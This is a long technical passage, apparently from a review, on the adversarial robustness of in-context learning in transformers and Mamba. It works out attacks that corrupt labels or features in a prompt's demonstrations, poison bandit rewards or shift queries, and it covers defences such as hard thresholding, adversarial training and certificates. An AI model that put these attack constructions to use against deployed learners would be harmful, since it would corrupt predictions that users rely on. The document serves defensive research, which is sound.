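In the earlier prompt with eight demonstrations, the true weight vector is (2, 1), and an adversary has changed one label at (√2, 0) from 2.83 to −65.1. The method's first fit gives (−10, 1). The corrupted demonstration has a residual of 50.9 in size, the three others on the same axis have residuals of 17.0, and the remaining four have residuals of zero. Dropping the demonstration with the largest residual leaves seven clean ones, and the second fit recovers (2, 1) exactly.

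The same procedure fails on the original prompt with four demonstrations. Only two of them carry information about the first coordinate, so after one label changes, the two contradict each other and their residuals tie. Guarantees in robust regression usually exclude such cases by assuming that the data are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains too many of the feature vectors. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) notes that its breakdown value does not hold without this assumption.

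For Gaussian features, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the method recovers w exactly if β is below 1/65 and the number of points is at least on the order of the dimension. A prompt would therefore need at least 66 demonstrations for the theorem to cover even one false label. The method seems to tolerate much more corruption in practice, since a variant still did well in an experiment with 40% of the labels corrupted.

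Another variant replaces the full refit with one gradient step on the points it has kept. A linear attention layer already takes a gradient step but lacks the operation that drops points with large residuals. A transformer would also need more than one layer to run this method, because computing residuals requires a provisional fit. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the size of the corruption, so a transformer of fixed depth might have too few layers to handle a very large corruption.

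### False features can hide a false label

Hard thresholding depends on corrupted points having large residuals. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) explains why this assumption often fails when the features are corrupted too. A point whose features are far from those of all the other points is a leverage point, and it pulls the least-squares fit towards itself. If its label is also wrong, it may still have a small residual and go undetected.

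If the adversary in the example moves the first demonstration to (100, 0) and labels it −1,000, least squares estimates the first coefficient as −9.99. The false demonstration has a residual of only 0.7, while the three clean ones on its axis have residuals of 17.0, so hard thresholding throws out a clean demonstration. The estimate stays near −10 in further rounds.

Least trimmed squares would still find the right answer here, because only the seven clean demonstrations fit a linear function exactly. But with 40 demonstrations, searching every subset of 30 means checking about 850 million of them. Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, point out a deeper problem. Even a complete search may settle on a subset that a linear function fits well although the same function does badly on the true distribution. They show that no method can rule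 this out without assuming something about the features. Their assumption, hypercontractivity, requires that for every direction v

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot x)^4\big]\le C^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot x)^2\big]^2$$

This assumption excludes features whose spread in some direction comes almost entirely from a few rare points, which an adversary could replace. Gaussian features satisfy it with C² = 3. Under a version of the assumption that an algorithm can verify, Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that tolerates a small constant fraction of false points. If the clean labels are exactly linear, as they are in the regression prompts, enough data can make the method's error arbitrarily small.

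The linear layer averages the products yx, whose mean is w for standard Gaussian features. The basic algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues estimates this mean more robustly. If a tenth of the points are corrupted, they must lie about 10 away from the mean to shift the average by 1, which adds about 10 to the variance. An unusually large variance therefore suggests corruption. The algorithm finds the direction in which the products vary most, removes those that lie further out in that direction than clean data would, and repeats.

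This leaves an error proportional to the length of w even if the clean labels are noiseless. Subtracting the provisional fit from the labels and running the filter again removes that dependence, for much the same reason that hard thresholding works on residuals. However, the guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² points, or about 2,000 for d = 20 and ε = 0.1, before counting constants and logarithmic factors.

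### A softmax head limits the reach of features but not of labels

The methods above judge a point by comparing it with the others. Softmax attention does something simpler, since it compares each demonstration with the query. In its most basic form, a softmax head predicts a weighted average of the labels:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,y_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}$$

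A trained head would also rescale or rotate the features before comparing them, and a full transformer combines many heads with other layers. In the basic form, changing the $i$-th label by $\delta$ moves the prediction by exactly $a_i\delta$, and the prediction always lies between the smallest and largest label because the weights are positive and sum to one.

In the prompt with four demonstrations and the query (1, 0), the demonstration at (√2, 0) has a weight of 0.65 and its opposite at (−√2, 0) has a weight of 0.04. The head predicts 1.72, slightly below the correct answer of 2. To force a prediction of −10, an adversary could change the label at (√2, 0) to about −15.3, half the size that the linear layer required. At (−√2, 0), the label would have to be about −309. Compared with the linear layer, softmax reduces the harm from a bad label on a demonstration unlike the query but increases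 it on a similar one. If labels can be arbitrarily large, its breakdown point is still 1/M.

Feature attacks, by contrast, change a demonstration's input. In the next table, the demonstration at (−√2, 0) keeps its label of −2.83 while its first coordinate changes, which makes the label false.

| First coordinate | Softmax weight | Softmax prediction | Linear layer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
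| −1.41 (clean) | 0.04 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 1.41 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −2.64 | −2.54 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −2.83 | −6.07 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −2.83 | −69.7 |

The adversary controls the whole prediction but cannot push it beyond the label it supplies. If labels are limited to +1 and −1, this cap prevents extreme outputs but not misclassification.

A joint attack is the most worrying case, because the adversary can place a demonstration where it gets nearly all the weight and label it with the target. A long prompt offers little protection. To get 99% of the weight, the demonstration's first coordinate has to reach 6.4 in a prompt of 4 demonstrations and 11.0 in one of 400, whereas the feature attack on the linear layer needed about a hundredfold increase over the same range. The example also shows why the bound of Li, Ildiz and colleagues grows exponentially with the sharpness of attention.

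Part of the problem comes from using a dot product to measure similarity. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) uses the identity

$$e^{x\cdot q}=e^{(\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2)/2}\,e^{-\lVert x-q\rVert^2/2}$$

The last factor is a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between x and q. The factor before it gives extra weight to long vectors. Normalising all features to the same length would remove that advantage, and the best an adversary could then do would be to copy the query. In 20 dimensions, with a kernel of width one, a copy would still typically receive more than 99.9% of the weight in a prompt of 40 demonstrations, because random feature vectors lie so far from the query.

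*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a softmax attention unit learns the width of a window around the query during training and predicts from the demonstrations inside it. The window widens when the training labels are noisier or the functions vary more slowly, which spreads the weight over more demonstrations and reduces the influence of each one. Too wide a window would blur the differences between demonstrations that the prediction depends on, which limits how much protection a model can gain this way.

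*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) finds that in classification, softmax attention performs a gradient step with a Gaussian kernel and a step size that adapts to the prompt's features. An adversary who changes features could therefore alter the step size as well as the weights.

### Random label flips cancel out in a linear transformer

Bounded labels make averaging much safer, especially if the errors are random. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, study a one-layer linear transformer that classifies points from two Gaussian clusters. Each task has a mean vector μ with a random direction, and a point with label y is

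$$x=y\mu+z$$

where z is Gaussian noise. They train the model on clean prompts, then flip each label in the test prompts independently with probability p.

The model again relies on the average of the products $y_ix_i$. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the M labels is wrong and the noise has unit variance in every direction, this average has the same distribution as

$$(1-2\hat p)\,\mu+\frac{z}{\sqrt M}$$

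Flipped labels weaken the signal but do not reverse it until more than half the labels are wrong. With 12 flips among 40 demonstrations, 40% of the signal remains. Frei and Vardi prove that for any fixed flip probability p below one half, the error approaches p if the prompt is long enough and the clusters are far enough apart. This is essentially the best possible result, since the test label is also flipped with probability p. The model can achieve it without noisy labels in training, but it needs well-separated clusters and, for the strongest guarantees, about as many training tasks as dimensions.

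They also find that the model can memorise wrong labels without doing worse on new queries, which they call benign overfitting. When the query is a copy of a demonstration, the dot product of its feature vector with itself is about d, which in high dimensions outweighs the other terms. The model then returns the label in the prompt, right or wrong. A new query matches no demonstration, so the flipped labels mostly cancel out. The effect requires d to be much larger than both M and M times the squared length of μ.

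### Mamba's gate suppresses familiar outliers

Averaging cannot correct for a majority of wrong labels. A model can do better only if some feature distinguishes the bad demonstrations from the good ones. In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Hongkang Li, Lu and colleagues analyse a model that learns to use such a feature.

In their classification tasks, each input contains one relevant pattern, which determines the label, and one irrelevant pattern. All the patterns are orthogonal. In training, a fraction $p_a$ of the demonstrations also contain an outlier pattern and have random labels. In testing, a fraction α contain outliers, and their labels can follow any rule. The query never contains an outlier. The researchers give the example of sentiment demonstrations in which the phrase "James Bond" always comes with a positive label.

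A one-layer Mamba model makes the prediction

$$\hat y=\sum_i G_i\,y_i\,p_i^{\top}A\,p_{\text{query}},\qquad G_i=g_i\prod_{j>i}(1-g_j)$$

where $p_i$ contains the features and label of demonstration i, and A is a trained matrix. The gate $g_i$ is a number between 0 and 1, calculated by applying a sigmoid function to $u\cdot p_i$ for some trained vector u. Setting every $G_i$ to 1 gives a linear transformer.

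The gate determines how much of a demonstration enters the model's running memory and how much of the earlier memory it erases. Suppose clean demonstrations have a gate value of 0.5 and outliers have 0.001. If the last three demonstrations are clean, outlier and clean, their weights are about 0.25, 0.0005 and 0.5. The outlier has almost no effect and leaves the earlier memory nearly intact. Hongkang Li and colleagues prove that training produces this behaviour, while the linear attention part learns to give more weight to demonstrations that share the query's relevant pattern.

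Their guarantee for Mamba holds when

$$\alpha<\min\left(1,\;\frac{p_a\,l_{\text{tr}}}{l_{\text{ts}}}\right)$$

where $l_{\text{tr}}$ and $l_{\text{ts}}$ are the lengths of the training and test prompts. In other words, a test prompt should contain fewer outliers than an average training prompt did. If training prompts had 12 outliers among 20 demonstrations, the theorem allows up to 60% outliers in test prompts of the same length, and almost any fraction in prompts of 12, provided enough clean demonstrations remain. It promises nothing for a model trained without outliers.

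For the linear transformer, the guarantee requires α below one half. Near that limit it also requires much longer prompts, about a hundred times longer at α = 0.45 if constants are ignored. Both results are sufficient conditions, so they don't prove that the linear transformer fails beyond one half, but experiments suggest that it does. In one-layer models trained with 60% outliers, Mamba's error stayed below 1% up to nearly 80% outliers, while the linear transformer's error was large above 50%.

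The comparison is less favourable to Mamba when softmax attention is included. In another experiment, three-layer models classified prompts in which half the demonstrations were outliers:

| Position of the outliers | Mamba | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the query | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| Random | 99.7% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Closest to the query | 82.7% | 94.0% | 99.3% |

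With 80% outliers at random positions, softmax attention reached about 96% accuracy, compared with 68% for linear attention. Softmax attention, like a gate, can therefore ignore marked outliers. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, Mamba's advantage over linear attention was only two to four percentage points.

### Attacks that use the query or the gate

The result for random flips weakens if the adversary chooses which labels to flip. The most damaging choices are the demonstrations whose features align best with the query. The following estimates assume that d = 1,000 and that the trained matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, as Frei and Vardi's analysis suggests. If the mean vector μ has squared length 100, flipping about 37% of the labels this way in a long prompt is enough to reverse a typical prediction. If the squared length is only about 32,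 flipping about 21% is enough.

Memorisation gives the adversary an even easier attack. In this example, an ordinary demonstration adds about 100 to the evidence for the correct label, whereas a copy of the query with the wrong label subtracts about 1,100. One such copy therefore outweighs about ten clean demonstrations, even though its features and label are of ordinary size. The attack works because the dimension is much larger than M times the squared length of μ, which is also the condition that lets the model memorise its prompt. The overfitting is benign only if nobody chooses the demonstrations with the query in mind.

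Mamba is vulnerable because the weight it gives a demonstration depends on position. If every clean demonstration has a gate of 0.5, the last one has more weight than all the earlier ones together. An adversary could make the last demonstration one with the query's relevant pattern, the wrong label and no outlier pattern. The gate would not suppress it, and it would determine the prediction alone. A linear transformer gives every position the same weight, so the change would hardly affect its prediction. Hongkang Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that demonstrations without an outlier pattern have correct labels. They did find a remedy for outliers that have the pattern and are near the query. Placing outliers there during the second half of training raised accuracy from 82.7% to 95.5%.

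An adversary who knows the gate could also make it admit a false demonstration. The theorem covers new outliers only if they are combinations of the training outliers with coefficients that have a positive sum. Training makes u point away from the outlier patterns, so a demonstration that contains one of them with its sign reversed would open the gate. In the example above, the gate would rise from 0.5 to about 0.999, so the false demonstration would enter the memory almost in full and erase 99.9% of what came before it. Hard thresholding is not open to this attack, because it tests how well a label fits the other demonstrations and ignores their order and any learned mark.

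## Adversarial training against corrupted demonstrations in regression

Statisticians designed hard thresholding and least trimmed squares by hand. A transformer might instead learn a robust method from data, but ordinary training does not favor one because its prompts are all clean. On clean prompts, a method that relies on all the demonstrations can do as well as one that checks them for corruption. Anwar and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training, in which the model trains on prompts that an adversary has attacked.

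### The training loop

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw ordinary regression prompts. For each one, take the adversary's target from an unrelated weight vector.
2. Pick one or three demonstrations at random and corrupt them with five steps of gradient search against the model's current weights.
3. Update the weights to reduce the squared error on the attacked prompts, with the correct labels as the answers.

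In adversarial pretraining, the model starts from random weights and trains on attacked prompts for 500,000 steps. In adversarial fine-tuning, it first trains on clean prompts for 500,000 steps and then on attacked prompts for 100,000. If each attack step takes about as much computation as a weight update, an adversarial training step takes about as much as six ordinary ones. Adversarial pretraining then takes about as much computation as 3 million ordinary steps, and adversarial fine-tuning about as much as 1.1 million.

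The attack targets only the query prediction, but the training loss includes the model's predictions of all the labels, each made from the demonstrations that precede it. With one corrupted demonstration in a random position, about half of these predictions use only clean data, and with three, about a quarter do. Adversarial training therefore includes a lot of ordinary training, which may help the model stay accurate on clean prompts.

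### What the trained models withstand

Anwar and colleagues tested 8-layer models with the same 100-step gradient search they had used on ordinary models. Adversarial training made the models more robust to the type of attack used in training, especially for feature attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well as adversarial pretraining, so the extra computation for pretraining brought little benefit.

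Models trained on three corrupted demonstrations were also substantially more robust when seven were corrupted, particularly after training on feature or joint attacks. The theoretical guarantee for the Mamba model in the previous section does not cover such an increase, because it requires a test prompt to contain fewer outliers than an average training prompt.

A model could achieve this in at least two ways. It might limit how far any one demonstration can move the prediction. Going from three corrupted demonstrations to seven would then multiply the largest possible shift by 7/3 and the squared error by about 5.4. Or it might identify the corrupted demonstrations and ignore them. The error should then hardly change, because the 33 remaining clean demonstrations are more than enough to determine 20 unknowns. Measuring how the ground-truth error grows with the number of corrupted demonstrations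 would help distinguish these explanations.

This problem has a perfect defence. A program could repeatedly pick 20 of the 40 demonstrations at random, solve for the weight vector and count how many of the 40 fit it exactly. If seven are corrupted, the true vector fits 33, and a false one fits at most 26 (the seven corrupted ones and 19 clean ones). About one in 240 random picks contains no corrupted demonstrations, so the program would soon find the true vector. Any error that remains after adversarial training is therefore a shortcoming of the learned method.

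Protection carried over less well between types of attack. Training on label attacks helped only modestly against feature and joint attacks, and training on feature attacks helped modestly against label attacks. This makes sense if the model learns to rely on whatever the adversary leaves alone, which is the features in a label attack and the label in a feature attack. Training on feature attacks helped considerably against joint attacks, as Anwar and colleagues expected, since 20 of the 21 numbers in a demonstration are features.

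Label training reduced clean accuracy moderately, while feature and joint training reduced it slightly. It's not obvious why joint training reduced it less than label training, since joint attacks also corrupt labels. The problem does not require a trade-off, because the program above makes no errors on clean prompts either.

Anwar and colleagues emphasise the targeted attack error in these comparisons, though they also report the ground-truth error. The targeted attack error can make a defence look better than it is. At α = 1, a model that ignored the prompt and always answered zero would have a targeted attack error of about 20, which looks robust, but its ground-truth error would also be about 20.

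### Five attack steps in training, a hundred in testing

The 100-step search is a harder test than the five-step attacks used in training, so the models learned to resist more than five-step attacks. However, a short attack also becomes weaker as the model becomes less sensitive. The table extends the earlier calculation for label attacks to five steps, assuming a learning rate of 100 in both training and testing. As before, s is how far the prediction moves per unit change in one label.

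| Sensitivity (s) | Distance covered in 5 steps | Distance covered in 100 steps | Label change that moves the prediction by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 100% | 120 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 87% | 600 |
| 0.003 | 1% | 16% | 2,000 |

Once s has fallen to 0.01, the training attacks barely affect the prediction, so further training does little to improve the model. At s = 0.003, the model would also do well against the 100-step search, but an adversary could still control its prediction with a large enough label. A range check would reject a label of 2,000, but the defence would have failed under a threat model with no limit on the values.

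Every search for corrupted features also starts from zero, in both training and testing. On a linear layer, this keeps the corrupted features parallel to the query. A model could learn to give less weight to demonstrations whose features are unusually short or parallel to the query. An attacker who started from the original features might produce corrupted features with neither property.

### Poisoned rewards in bandit problems

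A similar defence for decision-making shows how much the choice of test attack matters. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms and tries to find the one with the highest average reward. The agent is a decision-pretrained transformer, which predicts the best arm from a record of its past choices and rewards. Each past choice with its reward serves as a demonstration, so poisoning a reward resembles a label attack. But here the agent's choices determine what data it collects, so a false reward also affects the later record.

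The main experiment has five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 500 choices per run. The attacker can alter each reward with probability 0.4 by adding an amount that depends on the arm. A penalty limits the Euclidean norm of the five amounts to about 3. If the attacker uses the whole limit to subtract 3 from the best arm's altered rewards, that arm's average observed reward falls by 1.2, which makes it look worse than any other arm. But each altered reward is then shifted by ten standard deviations of the noise, so an agent could learn to recognise it.

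After ordinary pretraining, the transformer goes through 20 rounds of adversarial training on 200 bandit problems, each with its own attacker. In every round, the attackers learn by trial and error to reduce the agent's true reward, and the transformer learns to predict the best arm, which an oracle supplies, from the poisoned record. Sasnauskas and colleagues test the transformer with attackers trained against a model with a different random seed.

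They compare the transformer with two standard bandit methods, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB), and with robust versions of both, which they tuned because the original settings did poorly. The table gives the regret, the total true reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm.

| Method | Attackers trained against this method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
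| Adversarially trained transformer | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training cut the transformer's regret under a trained attacker by more than half, but slightly worsened its performance when there was no attack. The comparison with the classical methods is uneven because the transformer had been trained on the same distribution of problems and the same kind of attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that its advantage comes from having learned which rewards are plausible and how the attacker corrupts them.

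The random attack, which adds a random amount to each arm within the same budget, did more damage to the adversarially trained model than attackers trained to hurt it. The trained attackers therefore did not find the worst case. The model may have learned to recognise the patterns that trained attackers tend to converge on, which a random attack doesn't follow.

An adaptive attacker, which can see the agent's past choices, exposed a larger gap. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the transformer only against non-adaptive attackers, its regret was 22.8 under an attacker of that kind and 88.1 under an adaptive one, little better than the ordinary transformer's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the 88.1 to 37.1, but raised the regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3. (The figures for adaptive attackers vary a lot between runs.)

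Robustness extended to larger budgets, much as it extended from three to seven corrupted demonstrations in regression. A model trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 when the budget was 3, compared with 63.5 for the ordinary transformer. At a budget of 5, the regrets were 34.9 and 58.7. But a random attack with a budget of 5 raised the adversarially trained model's regret to 69.8, higher than the ordinary transformer's 58.3, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

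Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a model on random poisoning instead of trained attackers. With a fifth of the rewards poisoned, its regret was 24.3 under attackers built to target the ordinary transformer, compared with 17.1 after adversarial training. The ordinary transformer's regret under similar attacks was about 34, so random poisoning gave more than half of the reduction in regret that adversarial training did. The same control in regression would show how much the gradient search adds to training on randomly corrupted demonstrations.

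The results in other environments are mixed. In linear bandits, where the arms share an underlying weight vector, adversarial training reduced regret from about 71 to 2.5, while a robust linear method had about 35. In a small grid world, the adversarially trained model collected a reward of 242 under attack, compared with 144 for the ordinary transformer, when each faced attackers trained against it. Without an attack, it collected 13% less than the ordinary transformer. The method also depends on good answers from the oracle. In the five-armed problem, replacing 30% of them with the second-best arm raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2.

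### Stronger tests and certificates

These results suggest testing the regression models with longer searches and with different kinds of attack from those used in training. An attacker could start from the original values or from several random ones, and try a range of learning rates. It could also search for the most damaging demonstrations to corrupt. Anwar and colleagues choose them at random, but there are only 40 ways to pick one and 9,880 ways to pick three, so an attacker could try every choice. A search that maximises the ground-truth error would reveal failures that a search for one target misses.

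The sweep suggested earlier for single labels needs no gradients and is a standard tool of robust statistics. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) applies it to neural networks that estimate the mean of a normal distribution. It also estimates the networks' breakdown points by replacing a growing share of the data with −100. The networks were trained on data with random outliers, drawn from distributions with heavier or lighter tails. The network trained on the most extreme outliers learned to suppress outliers of any size. Those trained on milder outliers became more sensitive to extreme values, probably because such values never appeared in training. Training on five-step attacks could likewise leave the regression models sensitive to extreme values if the attacks rarely produce them.

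Fixed recipes for corrupting data are a much weaker test than attacks adapted to the model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries several on TabPFN, a transformer that predicts from a table of labelled examples in its prompt. Hub poison lowered TabPFN's average score across 49 classification datasets from 0.854 to 0.828, and centroid injection had no noticeable effect. TabPFN did better than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, but an adaptive attack might do far more damage. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) considers an attacker who selects which examples the model sees without changing any label or feature. Adversarial training on altered values does not address this threat.

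A certificate would prove that no adversary who changes up to k demonstrations can move the prediction beyond a stated range. Only such a proof could rule out attacks that every search has missed. Anwar and colleagues do not provide one. Certificates are more common for poisoned training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes defences that train models on separate parts of the data and combine their answers. In its experiments, this also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

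The same idea could protect a prompt if the model made a separate prediction from each of 15 groups of demonstrations and took the median. Seven corrupted demonstrations could spoil at most seven predictions, so the median would stay within the range of the other eight. But each group needs at least 20 demonstrations to determine 20 unknowns, so the prompt would need at least 300 demonstrations instead of 40.

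Nobody has yet identified the algorithm that the adversarially trained models run. Knowing it could also help researchers assess how robust the models are. If a model turned out to drop demonstrations with large residuals, for example, researchers could look for guarantees like those of hard thresholding, and would know to test the model with features corrupted so that a false label leaves only a small residual.

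## What is proved about adversarial pretraining when the query is perturbed

Theorems about perturbed queries address whether adversarial pretraining can make a model robust on new tasks when the prompt contains only clean demonstrations. If it can, developers would not have to repeat adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute, for every task. Because the theorems assume clean demonstrations, they do not cover hijacked demonstrations or adversarial suffixes.

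*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives the first theoretical evidence that this is possible, for a single layer of linear attention. In an unreviewed preprint from October 2026, Kumano proves stronger results for deeper models.

### Robust and non-robust features

Kumano and colleagues base their tasks on the distinction between robust and non-robust features in image classification. A robust feature, such as an object's shape, correlates so strongly with the label that a small perturbation cannot hide it. A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, also helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. A classifier that adds up many non-robust features can be very accurate on clean images and still fail under a change too small for a person to notice.

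There are d training tasks, one for each feature. In task c, feature c equals the label, +1 or −1. Every other feature has the same sign as the label and a random size between 0 and λ, where λ is less than 1. The adversary can shift each feature of the query by up to ε.

The model is a single linear attention layer with all its weights restricted to the range from 0 to 1. Training maximises the average margin under the worst permitted shift. With

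$$s_i=y_i+\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}$$

for each demonstration, the best layers for standard and adversarial pretraining work out to

$$\hat y_{\text{std}}=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^2\Big)\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_{\text{query},k},\qquad \hat y_{\text{adv}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,x_i^{\top}x_{\text{query}}$$

The standard layer sums the query's features and multiplies the total by a nonnegative number. The demonstrations affect only this number, so they cannot change the predicted class. The layer works during training because every feature has the same sign as the label in every task.

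The adversarially pretrained layer does learn from its prompt. In the training tasks, $s_i$ has the same sign as the label, so the layer gives more weight to features that followed the label strongly in the demonstrations. With d = 20, λ = 0.1 and a long prompt, it gives the robust feature about 20 times as much weight as each of the others.

The result depends on how strong the training attack is. The following table gives the optimal layer for d = 20 and λ = 0.1, along with the shift that would reduce its average margin to zero.

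| ε in training | Optimal layer | Shift that removes the average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.074 | Adds up the query's features | 0.098 |
| 0.098 | Weights features by how they behave in the demonstrations | 0.54 |
| 0.94 or more | Always outputs zero | None needed |

Training against a very weak attack therefore changes nothing. Kumano and colleagues also trained layers with stochastic gradient descent, and the learned weights matched the predicted ones in all three cases.

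The case in the last row matters more as the number of features grows. With λ = 0.1, the value of ε at which the optimal layer outputs only zeros falls from 0.94 for 20 features to 0.76 for 100 and about 0.08 for 10,000. A shift of 0.08 hardly affects a robust feature of size 1, but the adversary can apply it to thousands of non-robust features at once. The sign of the largest feature still gives the right label for any shift below 0.5, so the failure comes from the layer rather than the task. Kumano and colleagues conclude that no universally robust single-layer linear transformer exists in this case, but they prove only that no weights between 0 and 1 give a positive average margin. This leaves open whether negative weights could help.

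Learning from the prompt also makes the adversarially pretrained layer easier to hijack. Its formula multiplies each label by $x_i^{\top}x_{\text{query}}$, so an adversary who could set a label to any number could force any output with one demonstration, as in regression. The standard layer's classification is safe from this attack only because it does not use the information in the demonstrations.

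### Average margins on new tasks

The new tasks can have several robust features. Suppose there are $d_r$ robust features of average size α and $d_n$ non-robust features of average size β. Leaving out constants and positive factors, the average margins under attack behave like

$$\text{standard: } d_r\alpha+d_n\beta-(d_r+d_n)\varepsilon$$

$$\text{adversarial: } d_r\alpha^2+d_n\beta^2-(d_r\alpha+d_n\beta)\varepsilon$$

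The adversarially pretrained layer multiplies each feature by a weight roughly proportional to its size, which turns α into α² and β into β². This also reduces the effect of an attack on the small features. When ε is about β, the standard layer fails once there are more than about α/β non-robust features for each robust one, while the adversarially pretrained layer withstands up to about (α/β)². If robust features are 20 times as large as non-robust ones, these limits are 20 and 400. They are rough because the theorems do not specify the constants.

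Features unrelated to the label widen the difference. The standard layer gives them full weight, so the adversary can also use them to change the prediction, even though they don't make the layer more accurate. The adversarially pretrained layer gives them little weight if their variance is small and the prompt is long.

A positive average margin does not guarantee high accuracy. If nine queries each have a margin of −1 and a tenth has a margin of 10, the average is positive even though 90% of the predictions are wrong. Kumano criticizes the earlier work for this and instead proves bounds on the error rate.

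### What the single layer gives up

Relying on robust features can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose one feature of size 1 agrees with the label 90% of the time, while 20 features of size 0.1 always agree with it. The small features add up to 2 and outweigh the large one, so the standard layer is always right on clean queries. The adversarially pretrained layer mostly follows the large feature, so it is wrong 10% of the time.

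Kumano and colleagues also prove that the adversarially pretrained layer needs more demonstrations to perform well on clean queries. With 16 demonstrations and a large robust feature that barely predicts the label, the adversarially pretrained layer has a positive average margin for at most 88% of prompts, compared with more than 99.9% for the standard layer. This comparison is a poor measure of how quickly the two layers learn, because the standard layer would classify just as well if the demonstrations described another task.

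On real images, the adversarially pretrained layer was much more robust and only slightly less accurate. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, averaged over all 45 pairs of classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | ε | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.15 | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
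| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |

For these tests, Kumano and colleagues used the weights from their theorem instead of training a layer for each dataset. They also used the labelled training images to find the pixels whose values were negatively correlated with the label, and flipped the sign of those values. The flips give the standard layer information about the task that it cannot extract from the prompt.

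### Rotated Gaussian clusters

Kumano's preprint removes the sharp division between robust and non-robust features. Each task has two classes that form Gaussian clusters on opposite sides of the origin. A point with label y is

$$x=yUa,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

where U is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The mean μ and the covariance Σ are the same in every task, so only the orientation is new. The adversary can move the query by a distance of up to ρ = ε√d in any direction.

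Because the transformers are linear and no token can attend to the query x, the prediction has the form v·x for any number of layers, where v depends only on the demonstrations. The worst attack moves the query a distance ρ directly against v, which reduces the margin by ρ times the length of v. Training and testing can use this exact attack instead of a gradient search, which might miss the worst case.

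If v = Uh, the error rate under attack is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu^{\top}h-\rho\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma h}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The direction that minimises this error is

$$h_\tau=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where }\ \tau\lVert h_\tau\rVert=\rho$$

The number τ is zero without an attack and grows with ρ. Without an attack, the best classifier divides each feature's mean by its variance, so it relies most on consistent features. An attack changes the best direction as if τ were added to every feature's variance, which makes differences in consistency matter less.

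No classifier of any kind has a lower error under attack than $h_\tau$, so $h_\tau$ attains the robust Bayes error. Kumano proves this by considering an adversary that moves every point by $-y\tau Uh_\tau$, which brings the two clusters closer together. The best classifier for the shifted clusters makes as many errors as $h_\tau$ does under the attack that is worst for $h_\tau$. Kumano acknowledges that this result was already largely known.

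### A worked example with two features

Let two features have means of 1 and 3 and variances of 1 and 9, so μ = (1, 3) and Σ = diag(1, 9). Without an attack, the best weights are 1/1 and 3/9, a ratio of 3 to 1. The second feature has the larger mean but gets the smaller weight because its variance is nine times as large.

With τ = 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.3, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. The weight vector has length about 0.58, so this direction is best when the adversary can move the query by that much. The table also covers a stronger attack and compares the robust direction with the standard one.

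| Attack radius | τ | Ratio of best weights | Clean error of robust direction | Its error under attack | Standard direction's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 : 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.7 : 1 | 8.7% | 15.2% | 16.4% |
| 1.75 | 9 | 0.6 : 1 | 12.0% | 30.5% | 45.6% |

At a radius of 0.58, the robust direction prevents only about one error in 80 attacked queries and causes nearly one extra error in 100 clean queries. The benefit is much larger at a radius of 1.75, where the standard direction is little better than guessing.

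### Why r layers are enough

A linear transformer has no operation that inverts Σ + τI. It can, however, calculate averages over the prompt and multiply by them. In a long prompt, the average of yx reveals the rotated mean, and the average of xxᵀ reveals how the features vary. A single layer can use the mean as its direction, and further layers can multiply it by the covariance. In a simple construction, L layers can combine the vectors

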